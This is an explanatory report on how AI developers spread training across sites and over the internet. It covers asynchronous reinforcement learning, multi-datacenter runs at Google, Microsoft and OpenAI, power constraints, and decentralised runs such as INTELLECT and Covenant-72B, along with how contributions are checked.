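In synchronous reinforcement learning, the machines that generate rollouts wait while the trainer works and the new parameters are transferred, and then the trainer waits for new rollouts. Asynchronous reinforcement learning keeps both running by training on rollouts from an earlier version of the model. Staleness is the number of versions between the model that produced a rollout and the model being trained on it. Epoch AI says that two to five is common.

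INTELLECT-2 shows where the delay comes from. In one of its two main runs, sending out the parameters took about 14 minutes, collecting a batch of checked rollouts took another 22, and a round of training took 22. If the trainer finishes version 10 at minute 0, the rollouts from that version are ready at minute 36, while the trainer is working on version 12. It finishes version 12 at minute 44 and then starts using the version 10 rollouts, which are now two versions old, to produce version 13.

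The units used to measure staleness differ between papers. In INTELLECT-2, each round contained eight parameter updates, so "two steps" of staleness meant at least 16 updates.

Stale rollouts can harm learning because they show what the old model did, while the trainer needs to know how to improve the current one. The usual correction weights each token by the ratio

$$r = \frac{\text{probability under the current model}}{\text{probability under the older model}}$$

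and limits how much the trainer can gain by pushing $r$ far from 1. In standard GRPO this limit doesn't work in one case. If an attempt has a negative advantage and $r$ is very large, the update can be enormous. Jaghouar and colleagues found this to be a major cause of instability and capped $r$ at 4 in such cases. However, their "older model" was the trainer's own version at the start of the round. The ratio therefore corrected for changes within a round but not for the two rounds of delay caused by generation and distance.

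Experiments have given different results on how much staleness matters. Before the main runs, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with delays of up to four steps, and its rewards rose as fast as in synchronous training. Ruan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 800 steps and tested it on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. With a one-step delay, it solved 73% of the problems at least once in 16 tries. This fell to 67% with a two-step delay and 63% with a four-step delay. On an easier mathematics test, the scores for the same three delays were 90%, 89% and 89%, respectively.

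AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest drop amounts to three problems. But Jaghouar and colleagues compared rewards during training, which might not reveal worse performance on new problems. A one-step delay looks safe, but longer delays need better tests, preferably on large models.

Some staleness would remain even if everything ran in one data centre, because a long coding task can outlast several training steps. One remedy is to update the model's parameters mid-rollout, so that a newer version writes the later tokens. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did this when training its Composer 2 model.

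### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect ran INTELLECT-2 over two weeks in 2025. A trusted central cluster trained the model, while volunteers around the world generated the rollouts. Epoch AI counts more than 800 contributing nodes and, in December 2025, called the run the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run to date. It started from QwQ-32B, which had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, and used 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming problems as tasks.

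Anyone could contribute, so Prime Intellect had to guard against faked or careless work. Each contributor's software recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. Trusted machines checked a sample of the rollouts by recomputing those values. They could process a finished text all at once, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and checking usually took less than a minute.

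The trainer also discarded some valid rollouts. If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. Prime Intellect dropped such groups and kept generating until it had a full batch of useful ones. If the model solves a problem 98% of the time, all 16 attempts are correct in $0.98^{16} \approx 72\%$ of groups, so the machines have to generate 3.6 groups on average for each useful one. Very hard problems cause the same waste because all 16 attempts are often wrong.

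Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used 4.5 times as much computation as training, or about four times in a later passage. By that measure, the central cluster did about a fifth of the work. The ratio is surprisingly high if it counts the arithmetic actually performed. Training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so a ratio of 4.5 would mean 13 or 14 generated tokens for every token used in training. Either Prime Intellect discarded most of the output, or the figure reflects the machines' rated capacity, much of which sits idle during generation.

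The model's score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on AIME 2024 and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming benchmark, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues say the gains were small mainly because of QwQ-32B's earlier training. INTELLECT-2 is therefore stronger evidence that the loop can run over the internet than that it greatly improves a model. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 at a central site.

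### A trillion-parameter successor

Composer 2 used far more powerful hardware at fewer sites. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. The reinforcement learning job used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four, and Fireworks AI generated rollouts in the United States and Europe.

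After every training step, the trainer uploaded the changed parameters to shared cloud storage and each generating cluster downloaded them, so the clusters needed no direct connection to the trainer. The updates came to "a handful of gigabytes". *Laminar* (2025) had argued against using storage this way because moving full models over ordinary connections added 10 to 20 seconds to every rollout. Cursor avoided most of that delay by sending only the changes, in the background.

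In mixture-of-experts models, the trainer and the generating machines can send the same token to different experts, because they run different software and their calculations round slightly differently. Cursor's generating machines therefore returned a list of the experts used for every token in every expert layer, and the trainer reused most of those choices. These lists make the rollouts larger than plain text.

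Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own coding benchmark, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5, though some of the gain came from further pretraining on code. Parts of the generating and virtual-machine services failed during the run without stopping the training job. Ruan and colleagues write that no single region could have hosted all this, but Cursor's report gives other reasons for the design, including higher availability and the ability to expand each service separately.

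Cursor is moving towards a very large site for its next model. *Introducing Composer 2.5* announces a model trained from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation and the Colossus 2 data centre, which has the equivalent of a million H100s. Training from scratch includes pretraining, which benefits much more from having the chips together.

### Synthetic data and serving

Generating synthetic training data is even easier to spread out than reinforcement learning. The model usually stays fixed, so each site has to receive the parameters only once. Cursor, for example, made coding tasks by having a model remove a feature from a program but keep the feature's tests, so that the model in training has to rebuild it. Thousands of sites could make such tasks without exchanging anything. Serving users is also easy to spread out, because one person's request rarely depends on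 another's, and a few tens of milliseconds of network delay hardly matter when an answer takes seconds.

Each copy of the model still needs to stay at one site. Kimi K2.5 takes up about 1 TB at one byte per parameter, more than the 640 GB of memory in a server with eight H100s. The smallest useful site for such a model is therefore one or more whole servers with fast links between them.

Prime Intellect got around this in its data-generation project SYNTHETIC-2 by splitting the model's layers among machines, as in pipeline parallelism. Over long distances, each answer takes a long time to generate. In training, all the tokens of a text can pass through the pipeline together, but in generation each token has to go through every machine before the next one can start. With four machines in a loop and 50 milliseconds between neighbours, network delay alone is 200 milliseconds per token, or about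 33 minutes for an answer of 10,000 tokens. The machines can work on other answers in the meantime, so total output may still be high.

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, also limits generation. To produce one token with a 32-billion-parameter model, an H100 has to read all 64 GB of parameters. This takes 19 milliseconds at about 3.35 TB per second, while the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Operators therefore generate many texts at once, so that each read of the parameters is used for all of them. This works best on machines with enough spare memory for many texts, and a scattered pool of small machines may have little.

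Long texts need a lot of memory because the model stores keys and values for every earlier token. For Llama 3 405B, this store takes up

$$126\ \text{layers} \times 8\ \text{sets} \times 2 \times 128\ \text{numbers} \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 0.5\ \text{MB per token},$$

or about 68 GB for a text of 131,072 tokens. Sending that to another site takes nearly a minute at 10 gigabits per second. The text itself is only about half a megabyte, but a new site that received just the text would have to recompute the store. Fireworks AI therefore sends later turns of a rollout back to the machine that handled the earlier ones. A long conversation or coding task thus tends to stay where it began, though new ones can start anywhere. Many newer models compress the store, which makes moving it easier.

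### How developers divide their computing power

How much this matters depends on the share of a developer's computing power that goes to work that can be spread out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers each used the equivalent of between about 0.6 million H100s (SpaceXAI) and 1.7 million (OpenAI) at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly in 2025 between serving and research and development, which includes training. In 2024 a larger share had gone to research and development. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts research and training at more than half of Anthropic's 2025 computing costs.

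AI developers use most of their research and development computing for work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI found that experiments and other research took the larger share at OpenAI in 2024, and its *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports the same pattern at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments often need tightly connected chips too, but most are much smaller than the final run, so a scheduler can send each one to any site with enough free chips.

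If OpenAI's research spending followed the same pattern in 2025, final training runs took less than a quarter of its computing power. The share could be smaller, because Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's figures probably exclude the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models. Including those chips could add up to 25% to the total, which would lower the limit to as little as a fifth. Final runs also include reinforcement learning, much of which can be done at other sites.

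These are shares of a whole year's computing, but a developer wants its final run finished in months. If final runs take 20% of the year's total but all happen within four months, they occupy 60% of the chips during that time. A developer could therefore do most of its work at scattered sites and still want one very large cluster, or several closely linked ones, for part of the year.

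## How the large AI companies use several sites

Google, Meta and OpenAI have each said they trained a large model on more than one cluster of chips. They rarely reveal how far apart the clusters were, and "multiple data centres" could mean two buildings on one campus or two sites in different states. The table lists the main claims and the kind of evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence | Distance between sites |
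|---|---|---|
| Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra at several sites | Google's own statements | Undisclosed |
| Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several data centres | Google's own statement | Undisclosed, perhaps neighbouring buildings |
| Google can train one model across several campuses in a region | Analysts' report | About 25 to 80 km |
| Meta trained Llama 4 in several buildings | Meta's own statement | Very short |
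| OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters | OpenAI's own statement | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, Texas | OpenAI's own statement | One site |
| Anthropic was preparing in 2024 to train at several campuses | Analysts' report | Unknown |
| Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites have trained a model together | Inference from the network between them | About 1,100 km |

### Google

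Google has disclosed the most about how it joined its sites. According to *Gemini* (2023), the Gemini Team's report on the first Gemini models, Google trained the largest, Ultra, on TPU v4 chips in several data centres. The chips were in "SuperPods" of 4,096, each with its own fast network. Google split the model among the chips of each SuperPod and used data parallelism between SuperPods. Training was synchronous, and Google's existing network was fast enough to support it.

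Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that Google had used "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". In DCD's *Training Gemini*, he declines to say how many, but says that the other sites provide resilience if one has a power problem, and that several sites have room and electricity for more machines than a single site.

Google used the same arrangement for Gemini 2.5, with several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), also by the Gemini Team, reports that hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Each wait for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more, so three failures an hour would have wasted half the run. Google's elastic data parallelism cut each pause to tens of seconds. The chips were computing 93.4% of the time. About half of the rest went to these pauses, and half to rare cases where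 the elastic method failed.

Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, call this a goodput of 93% and set it beside 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The 97% counts only time spent on useful new steps, whereas about 4.5% of the steps computed for Gemini 2.5 were repeats or later discarded. Leaving those out gives

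$$0.934 \times (1 - 0.045) \approx 89\%.$$

The later run was larger and therefore had more failures, so the drop isn't evidence that distance did any harm.

Google doesn't define "datacenters" in its reports, so outsiders have tried to work out how far apart the sites were. Epoch AI used the amount of computation that Gemini 2.5 probably needed to estimate that Google used 2 to 20 pods, drawing 20 to 200 megawatts. It suspects that the pods were in two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps in New Albany, Ohio. But it assumed a peak speed of 918 trillion operations per second per chip, whereas Jouppi and colleagues list 459 trillion for both 16-bit and 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. The lower speed doubles the estimates to 4 to 40 pods and 40 to 400 megawatts. The smallest number of pods would still fit in a few buildings, but the largest would fill a large campus or need part of a second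 one.

*Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that Google's software could run synchronous training across several campuses in the same region. One such region, in Iowa and Nebraska, had three campuses about 25 km from one another and a fourth about 80 km away in Lincoln. A signal crosses 80 km of fibre in 0.4 milliseconds, so the distance would hardly slow training there.

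Google now presents multi-site training as a normal requirement. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*, write that training needs more power and space than one data centre has. In their design, a whole campus works as one computer, and Google's older Jupiter network joins separate sites for very large runs. Google Cloud advertises training clusters of more than a million TPUs over several sites. One Virgo network connects up to 134,000 chips, so a million-TPU cluster would need at least eight. Google is describing what it can connect and doesn't name a model trained that way.

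### Microsoft

Microsoft has built two very large sites, called Fairwater, with the stated aim of training one model across both. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025 and has a dedicated fibre connection to the Wisconsin site. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* gives the distance as roughly 700 miles (1,100 km), similar to that in Nvidia's test between Chicago and Virginia.

According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), each site has a single network that can connect hundreds of thousands of Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, and the racks fill two storeys to keep the cables short. A separate network, the AI WAN, links the Fairwater sites to each other and to older supercomputers. The post reports that Microsoft added over 120,000 miles of new fibre in a year, but according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the AI network also includes some fibre that the company had bought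 years earlier. The total probably represents less cable than it suggests, because telecoms companies usually count each strand separately. By that convention, a 700-mile cable with about 170 strands would count as about 120,000 miles of fibre.

Alistair Speirs, a general manager for Azure infrastructure, described Fairwater as "a network of sites supporting that one job". However, neither announcement names a model trained at both sites. Microsoft also gives the network a more modest purpose, moving different kinds of work between sites to keep all the GPUs busy, and job scheduling is enough for much of that.

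Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said that nobody had yet run into the problem of training across regions because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. If he was right, Google's earlier training runs stayed within one region.

Microsoft expects the linked sites to support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. Synchronous training of a model that large would strain the network. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 200 trillion parameters has a gradient of 3.2 petabits, which would take 8 seconds to send even at 400 terabits per second, the network's maximum according to a Microsoft executive. Microsoft would have to use much longer steps, compress the gradients or synchronise less often. For a model with one trillion parameters, the same exchange would take 0.04 seconds.

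### OpenAI

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on several clusters. Glenn Lockwood's notes on *GPT 4.5* quote Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the computing power the model needed "was not available as part of one cluster". A cluster is a group of machines on one network, so two clusters can be next door to each other, and the quotation does not give the distance between the ones OpenAI used.

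At least one later model, GPT-5.5, needed only one site. According to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age*, the company trained it at Abilene, Texas, the main site of its Stargate building programme. In its account of the MRC network protocol, OpenAI also lists Microsoft's Fairwater among the places where it trains frontier models, but this doesn't show that it trains any one model at both. Abilene runs on Oracle's cloud, so a joint run would need a fast link between Oracle's and Microsoft's networks.

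OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes the interview in which he said this. The article also interprets a similar figure from Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as 100,000 server racks. Huang almost certainly meant GPUs, because that many racks would hold 7.2 million of them, nearly twice as many as in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design.

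Brockman's figure doesn't show how many sites OpenAI used, but one could have been enough. Epoch AI assumes that a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs uses about 196 kilowatts, including cooling, so 100,000 GPUs would need roughly 270 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts Abilene's capacity in 2026 at 0.3 gigawatts, and another version of the report puts it at 0.6, either of which would have been enough for this run. The higher figure seems more likely, because about four of the eight buildings were operating and the finished site should have 1.2 gigawatts.

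PC Gamer also reports plans for 400,000 GPUs. If each used as much power as the current ones, they would need about 1.1 gigawatts, nearly the full power capacity of the finished Abilene site.

The run also needed only a minority of OpenAI's chips. By rated speed, a Blackwell GPU of this type is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 100,000 of them are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. That is about 15% of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

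### What analysts expected in 2024

In September 2024, Patel and colleagues reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all working to extend their training from one site to several campuses. They also made several forecasts, only some of which proved accurate.

They expected Microsoft and OpenAI to connect very large campuses and run giant training jobs across the country. Microsoft has connected campuses but hasn't identified such a job in its announcements. They thought a petabit per second between regions was reasonable in the near future, which is two and a half times the maximum Microsoft gave in 2025. They also described clusters of over 300,000 GPUs planned for 2025. OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs came in 2026, although a cluster can be much larger than any one run on it.

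Another forecast was that Google would be able to train at gigawatt scale across several campuses in 2025. Google Cloud's million-chip claim makes this plausible by 2026, since a million chips would need about a gigawatt even at the power draw of the older TPU v5p. Training Gemini 2.5 probably took much less power.

Patel and colleagues also believed that developers were moving back to asynchronous training, in which sites don't wait for one another at every step. That hasn't happened in the frontier runs whose methods are public. Gemini 2.5 was trained synchronously, and Russinovich says all the GPUs in a Fairwater job update the model at the same time. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo is asynchronous, but the published tests used much smaller models.

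### The power argument for several sites

Microsoft says it built its second Fairwater site so far from the first because of where land and power were available. The wait for a grid connection is a large part of the difficulty in getting power. Epoch AI reports that requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. Developers can turn empty land into a working data centre in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a building could be ready more than two and a half years before its grid connection.

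Dividing a run among several sites shortens this wait only if each site is small enough. In Epoch AI's design, each of the 23 sites draws at least 300 megawatts, so all of them would go through the same slow process. Their advantage is that they would be near power plants with spare capacity.

The American grid could supply more power to new data centres if they used less when demand peaks. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that cutting back for 22 hours a year would make another 76 gigawatts available. This suits multi-site training fairly well, because a site that has to cut back can take a smaller share of each batch while the others take more. Even if the 23 sites all cut back at different times, only one would be affected at a time, for a total of 506 hours, or 21 days, a year.

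Utilities have their own reasons to prefer smaller customers. To serve a campus of several gigawatts, a utility may have to build expensive transmission lines, which it could struggle to pay for if demand for AI fell or the developer went bankrupt. A 300-megawatt customer that fails is easier to replace. Very large loads can also destabilise the local grid, especially when their consumption changes suddenly.

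Separate sites also make it easier to expand in stages. An owner can link a new site to an older one without finding more land or power next door, and the sites don't have to be the same size. Patel and colleagues give the example of one campus with 100,000 GPUs and another with 75,000. The smaller campus would process about 75% as much of each batch as the larger one, so both would finish at about the same time.

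### The case for one campus

Despite these advantages, Epoch AI expects companies to choose a single large campus if they can get one. Long links add parts that can fail, and they make it harder to save checkpoints, schedule work and keep the chips synchronised. The owner also has to deal with permits, regulators and builders in several places, and a cable that crosses state lines needs its own permits.

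A campus also makes it easier for the developer to change training methods. Any method that works over several sites will work on one campus, but the reverse isn't true. If the next advance needs constant traffic between all the chips, a company with 23 scattered sites might not be able to use it at full scale. The recent growth of reinforcement learning and synthetic data favours scattered sites, but nobody knows whether that will last, and a data centre has to remain useful for years.

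The argument about failures is weaker than the other two. Extra links create extra failures, but with several sites, one power cut doesn't stop every chip. In Gemini 1.0's training, Google kept copies of the model's state in the memory of different machines. After a failure, it could restore the state from an intact copy instead of reading a checkpoint from storage. With copies at different sites, a run could in principle survive the loss of a whole site, provided the software can carry on without the missing chips, as Google's does when it loses smaller groups of chips.

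Some developers avoid the grid queue by generating their own electricity. At least three of OpenAI's seven Stargate sites will have gas plants, which Epoch AI expects to save time but raise costs. Generating more than a gigawatt off-grid requires major infrastructure, such as a large gas pipeline, and in 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with that much off-grid power.

### How fast single sites are growing

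In 2025 Epoch AI forecast that developers would probably build multi-gigawatt data centres before spreading their training over distant sites. In its conclusion, it expected that single sites would grow to "up to a gigawatt" and that, beyond 10 gigawatts, companies would turn to several sites, but it did not say what would happen between those two levels.

Single sites have grown quickly since then. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that the record for power has doubled every ten months since the middle of that year. In annual terms, that is

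$$2^{12/7} \approx 3.3 \text{ times the computing power and } 2^{12/10} \approx 2.3 \text{ times the electricity.}$$

Computing power per watt therefore grew by about 1.4 times a year, so larger power supplies contributed more to the growth than more efficient chips did.

In December 2025 the largest site was Microsoft's Fairwater in Atlanta. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that it could do 23 such runs a month. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 250 runs a month by the end of 2027. Lee expected Fairwater in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 by then, so construction plans roughly match the trend for at least another year.

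SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is now the largest AI campus, with computing power equivalent to a million H100s. It probably draws about a gigawatt, since Epoch AI expects the finished Abilene site to have the same computing power and draw 1.2 gigawatts.

The forecast has held up so far, but its hardest test is still to come. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at one site, and Cursor has chosen a single campus for its next model. Google split Gemini 2.5's training among data centres while using well under a gigawatt, but those sites may have been close together. The clearest evidence against the forecast is Microsoft's network, which joined two sites 1,100 km apart before either reached several gigawatts. A published training run that used both sites would be much stronger evidence.

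If the power trend continues, single sites could keep up with the largest runs for several more years. A single site would reach 10 gigawatts in late 2029 if power doubled every ten months from the 350 megawatts of the first Colossus site in 2025. Training clusters would need that much at about the same time, according to projections cited by Epoch AI. The developer Crusoe says its planned Wyoming campus could expand from 1.8 to 10 gigawatts. Supplying that much electricity in one place would be difficult, since even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. John Ketchum, the head of the utility NextEra, said some sites could readily support one gigawatt but five gigawatts would "take some work".

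## Training over the public internet

The organiser of an internet-pooled run, unlike Google or Microsoft, owns few or none of the machines and has to rely on their owners' internet connections. The machines vary in speed and memory and can drop out without warning. Some owners may also send back useless or harmful results, so the organiser needs a way to check what they return.

Even institutions that trust one another have trouble combining their hardware. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, describe university clusters whose firewalls block incoming connections and whose chips use different number formats. The mismatched formats can cause silent errors when the software combines the chips' gradients. They consider these problems unsolved at the scale that open participation would require. Their tests across several universities used models of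 up to about 1 billion parameters.

### Why a home connection is too slow

Epoch AI calculated how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, by plain data parallelism over home connections. A typical connection uploads 60 megabits per second. Each machine has to send and receive a full gradient at every step, and at 32 bits per number that takes

$$\frac{2 \times (671\times10^{9}) \times 32\ \text{bits}}{60\times10^{6}\ \text{bits per second}} \approx 716{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 8\ \text{days}.$$

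The run needs about 235,000 steps, so communication alone would take about 5,000 years.

Low-communication training would cut this total by a factor of 4,000, to a little over a year, if the machines exchanged updates every 500 steps, as in the first DiLoCo tests, and sent four bits per number. Memory would still be a problem, because the parameters alone take up 1.3 TB at 16 bits each, while a good gaming GPU has 24 or 32 GB. An organiser can either require servers that hold a whole copy of the model, which limits both the model's size and who can join, or split each copy among several machines.

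### Whole copies on large servers

Prime Intellect required each participant to hold a whole copy of INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model with 10 billion parameters that was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Up to 14 approved participants took part at a time, each with a server of eight H100s. They used DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 100 steps at eight bits per number. According to Epoch AI, the servers trained for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for 7, which would leave the chips idle 16% of the time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) puts the average synchronisation at 8.3 minutes, which would raise the idle time to 18%.

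INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gets 25%. Meta's Llama 2 7B, trained with about 40% more computation, scored 41.7%. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1's overall ability was similar to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from about the same time trained with a similar amount of computation. INTELLECT-1 therefore performed poorly for its size, but not clearly so for the amount of computation used to train it.

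Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* later announced a larger attempt. The start-up planned to train Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens over its Psyche network. Psyche's compression method resembles the one used for JPEG images. Each machine keeps a running average of its gradients, converts it into frequencies and sends only the positions and signs of the strongest ones.

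Consilience trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, or 6% of the planned total, according to Lidin and colleagues. They describe the run as ongoing, but Nous Research presents it as a finished test in *The Next Phase of Psyche* and turns to other models. Consilience scored below INTELLECT-1 on all seven benchmarks in Lidin and colleagues' comparison, despite using almost five times as much computation. This is weak evidence against the compression method, because the run ended early and was designed without the usual final stage of training on higher-quality data.

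Covenant-72B, from the company Covenant AI, has 72 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join without approval, but participants were expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, so this was not a run on home computers. Each server trained alone for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes. From every block of 4,096 parameters it then sent the 64 largest changes, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. Compared with a full update at 32 bits per number, this is smaller by a factor of

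$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 32}{64 \times (2+12)} \approx 146.$$

Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds on average, over links of at most 110 megabits per second up and 500 down. These figures are inconsistent. Even compressed, an update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, which would take 2.4 minutes to upload at that speed, and downloading the updates of 19 other servers would take 10 minutes. Speeds eight times as high would bring the time much closer to 70 seconds, so Lidin and colleagues may have written megabits where they meant megabytes. In that case, the run needed several gigabits per second, far more than most homes have.

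Covenant-72B is competitive with older models trained in ordinary data centres. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which used about 1.8 times as much computation. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for Llama 2. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two models were trained on different data. The run shows that open training over the internet can produce a sound model of this size, but not how much better the same computation would have done in one data centre.

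### Splitting the model between home GPUs

The start-up Pluralis Research uses pipeline parallelism with one stage per participant, so token vectors must cross the internet between stages. In Pluralis-8B, each vector has 5,120 numbers, and a sequence of 4,096 tokens comes to about 336 megabits at 16 bits per number. Sending a sequence at 200 megabits per second, the minimum download speed for joining the run, takes 1.7 seconds. The contributors' stages typically needed less than 0.3 seconds to process one.

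Pluralis's technique, which it calls Protocol Models, makes the vectors about 100 times smaller by restricting what the layers can produce. A point on a flat sheet of paper needs only two coordinates, even though the sheet is in three-dimensional space. In the same way, Pluralis confines the output of each layer to a small subspace of the 5,120 dimensions. It does this by giving the output matrices the form

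$$W = ZU_k^{\top},$$

where $U_k$ defines the subspace and has only $k$ columns. At 100-fold compression $k$ is about 51, so a machine can send 51 numbers per token and the next one can rebuild the full vector from them. The transfer then takes about 17 milliseconds plus the network delay.

According to Epoch AI, Pluralis had already used this technique for an 8-billion-parameter model and a volunteer run with 7.5 billion parameters. Agora, the system behind Pluralis-8B, added ways to cope with machines that join and leave. Small programs called trainers, which need no GPU, send each sequence through one machine per stage. They favour machines that respond quickly and skip those that don't respond. In the backward pass, the sequence returns through the same machines, because different copies of a stage have slightly different parameters. In a test by Avraham and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter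 model learned noticeably more slowly when other machines were allowed to handle the backward pass.

The copies of each stage average 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps. A new contributor starts from an out-of-date saved copy, then spends 400 steps absorbing the averages and another 100 preparing its optimiser. At about 49 seconds per step, nearly seven hours pass before its updates count.

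The run coped well with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. After many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. Nvidia L40S cards processed more sequences than RTX PRO 6000 cards, even though the latter have about 40% higher rated speed. This was partly because the L40S machines tended to have shorter network delays. Bandwidth above the minimum made no difference.

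Pluralis-8B's loss was slightly higher than in a similar run on a dedicated cluster, which covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines and connections but not the effect of restricting the layers.

The run was also less decentralised than the number of contributors suggests. At most about 60 outside machines took part at once, alongside 44 of Pluralis's own. Pluralis ran the first and last stages entirely and did all the averaging. Avraham and colleagues emphasise that no participant holds the complete model, which could let contributors share in its earnings. But Pluralis had machines in every stage, so it could assemble the whole model.

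The pool had the rated speed of about 40 H100s. It was 63% as efficient as an ordinary H100 cluster, so about 25 H100s in one place could have done the same work in the same time.

### Checking contributions

Prime Intellect checked rollouts for INTELLECT-2. Training updates are harder to check because the direct method is to repeat the training that produced them, which would double the computation. Two machines that run the same training correctly can also get slightly different results, because rounding depends on the chip and the order of the additions.

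Nous Research duplicates some of the work and compares the results using several measures of similarity. If the similarity thresholds are too strict, the system rejects honest work, and if they are too loose, an attacker can steer the model with small, repeated changes. When the company announced Psyche, it had a theoretical verification scheme but called a practical one an open problem.

Covenant-72B's organisers instead tested whether each participant's update improved the model. A program called a validator measured the model's loss on a small sample of text before and after applying the update. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. Training on a text normally helps most with that text, so a participant whose update helped more with other text had probably copied someone else's work or ignored its assignment, and got a negative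 score. In each round the validator used at most 20 of the updates, and a blockchain system paid participants for their contributions. The software also scaled every update relative to the median size to prevent any one participant from dominating.

This test takes much less computation than repeating the work, and it is good at catching participants who skip work. It is less good at catching sabotage, because an update could improve the average loss and still introduce a harmful behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

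Agora mainly screens machines before they join. Each must prove that it runs unmodified software and meets minimum requirements for memory, bandwidth and delay. It then receives a digital credential that expires unless Pluralis renews it. During the run, machines that failed two out of three averaging rounds removed themselves.

### The distance to the frontier

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest completed pretraining run over the public internet as of December 2026, in both parameters and computation. The table compares it with the other main runs. The FLOP figures come from the rule of six, except the one for Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues measured.

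| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | $6\times10^{22}$ | Approved owners of H100 servers |
| Consilience (ended early) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | $2.9\times10^{23}$ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | $4.8\times10^{23}$ | Anyone with a B200 server |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | $3.1\times10^{22}$ | Owners of suitable GPUs, mostly consumer models |

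Pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 20 times as much computation as Covenant-72B did. Even a run on donated computing can be larger than Covenant-72B's. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open model with 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. Training it requires about $2.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B, and one foundation donated most or all of the GPU time.

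In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-pooled runs used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But the computation they used was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both rates continued, internet-pooled runs would match frontier training in about five and a half years, or mid-2031, so Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade.

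Epoch AI doubted that organisers could attract enough chips, but did not expect bandwidth to be the main obstacle. It calculated that sending fewer and smaller numbers would allow a model eight times as large as INTELLECT-1 to be trained over similar connections. Covenant-72B, then still in training, turned out 7.2 times as large, though it probably had faster links. Epoch AI used two existing networks to estimate how many chips organisers might attract.

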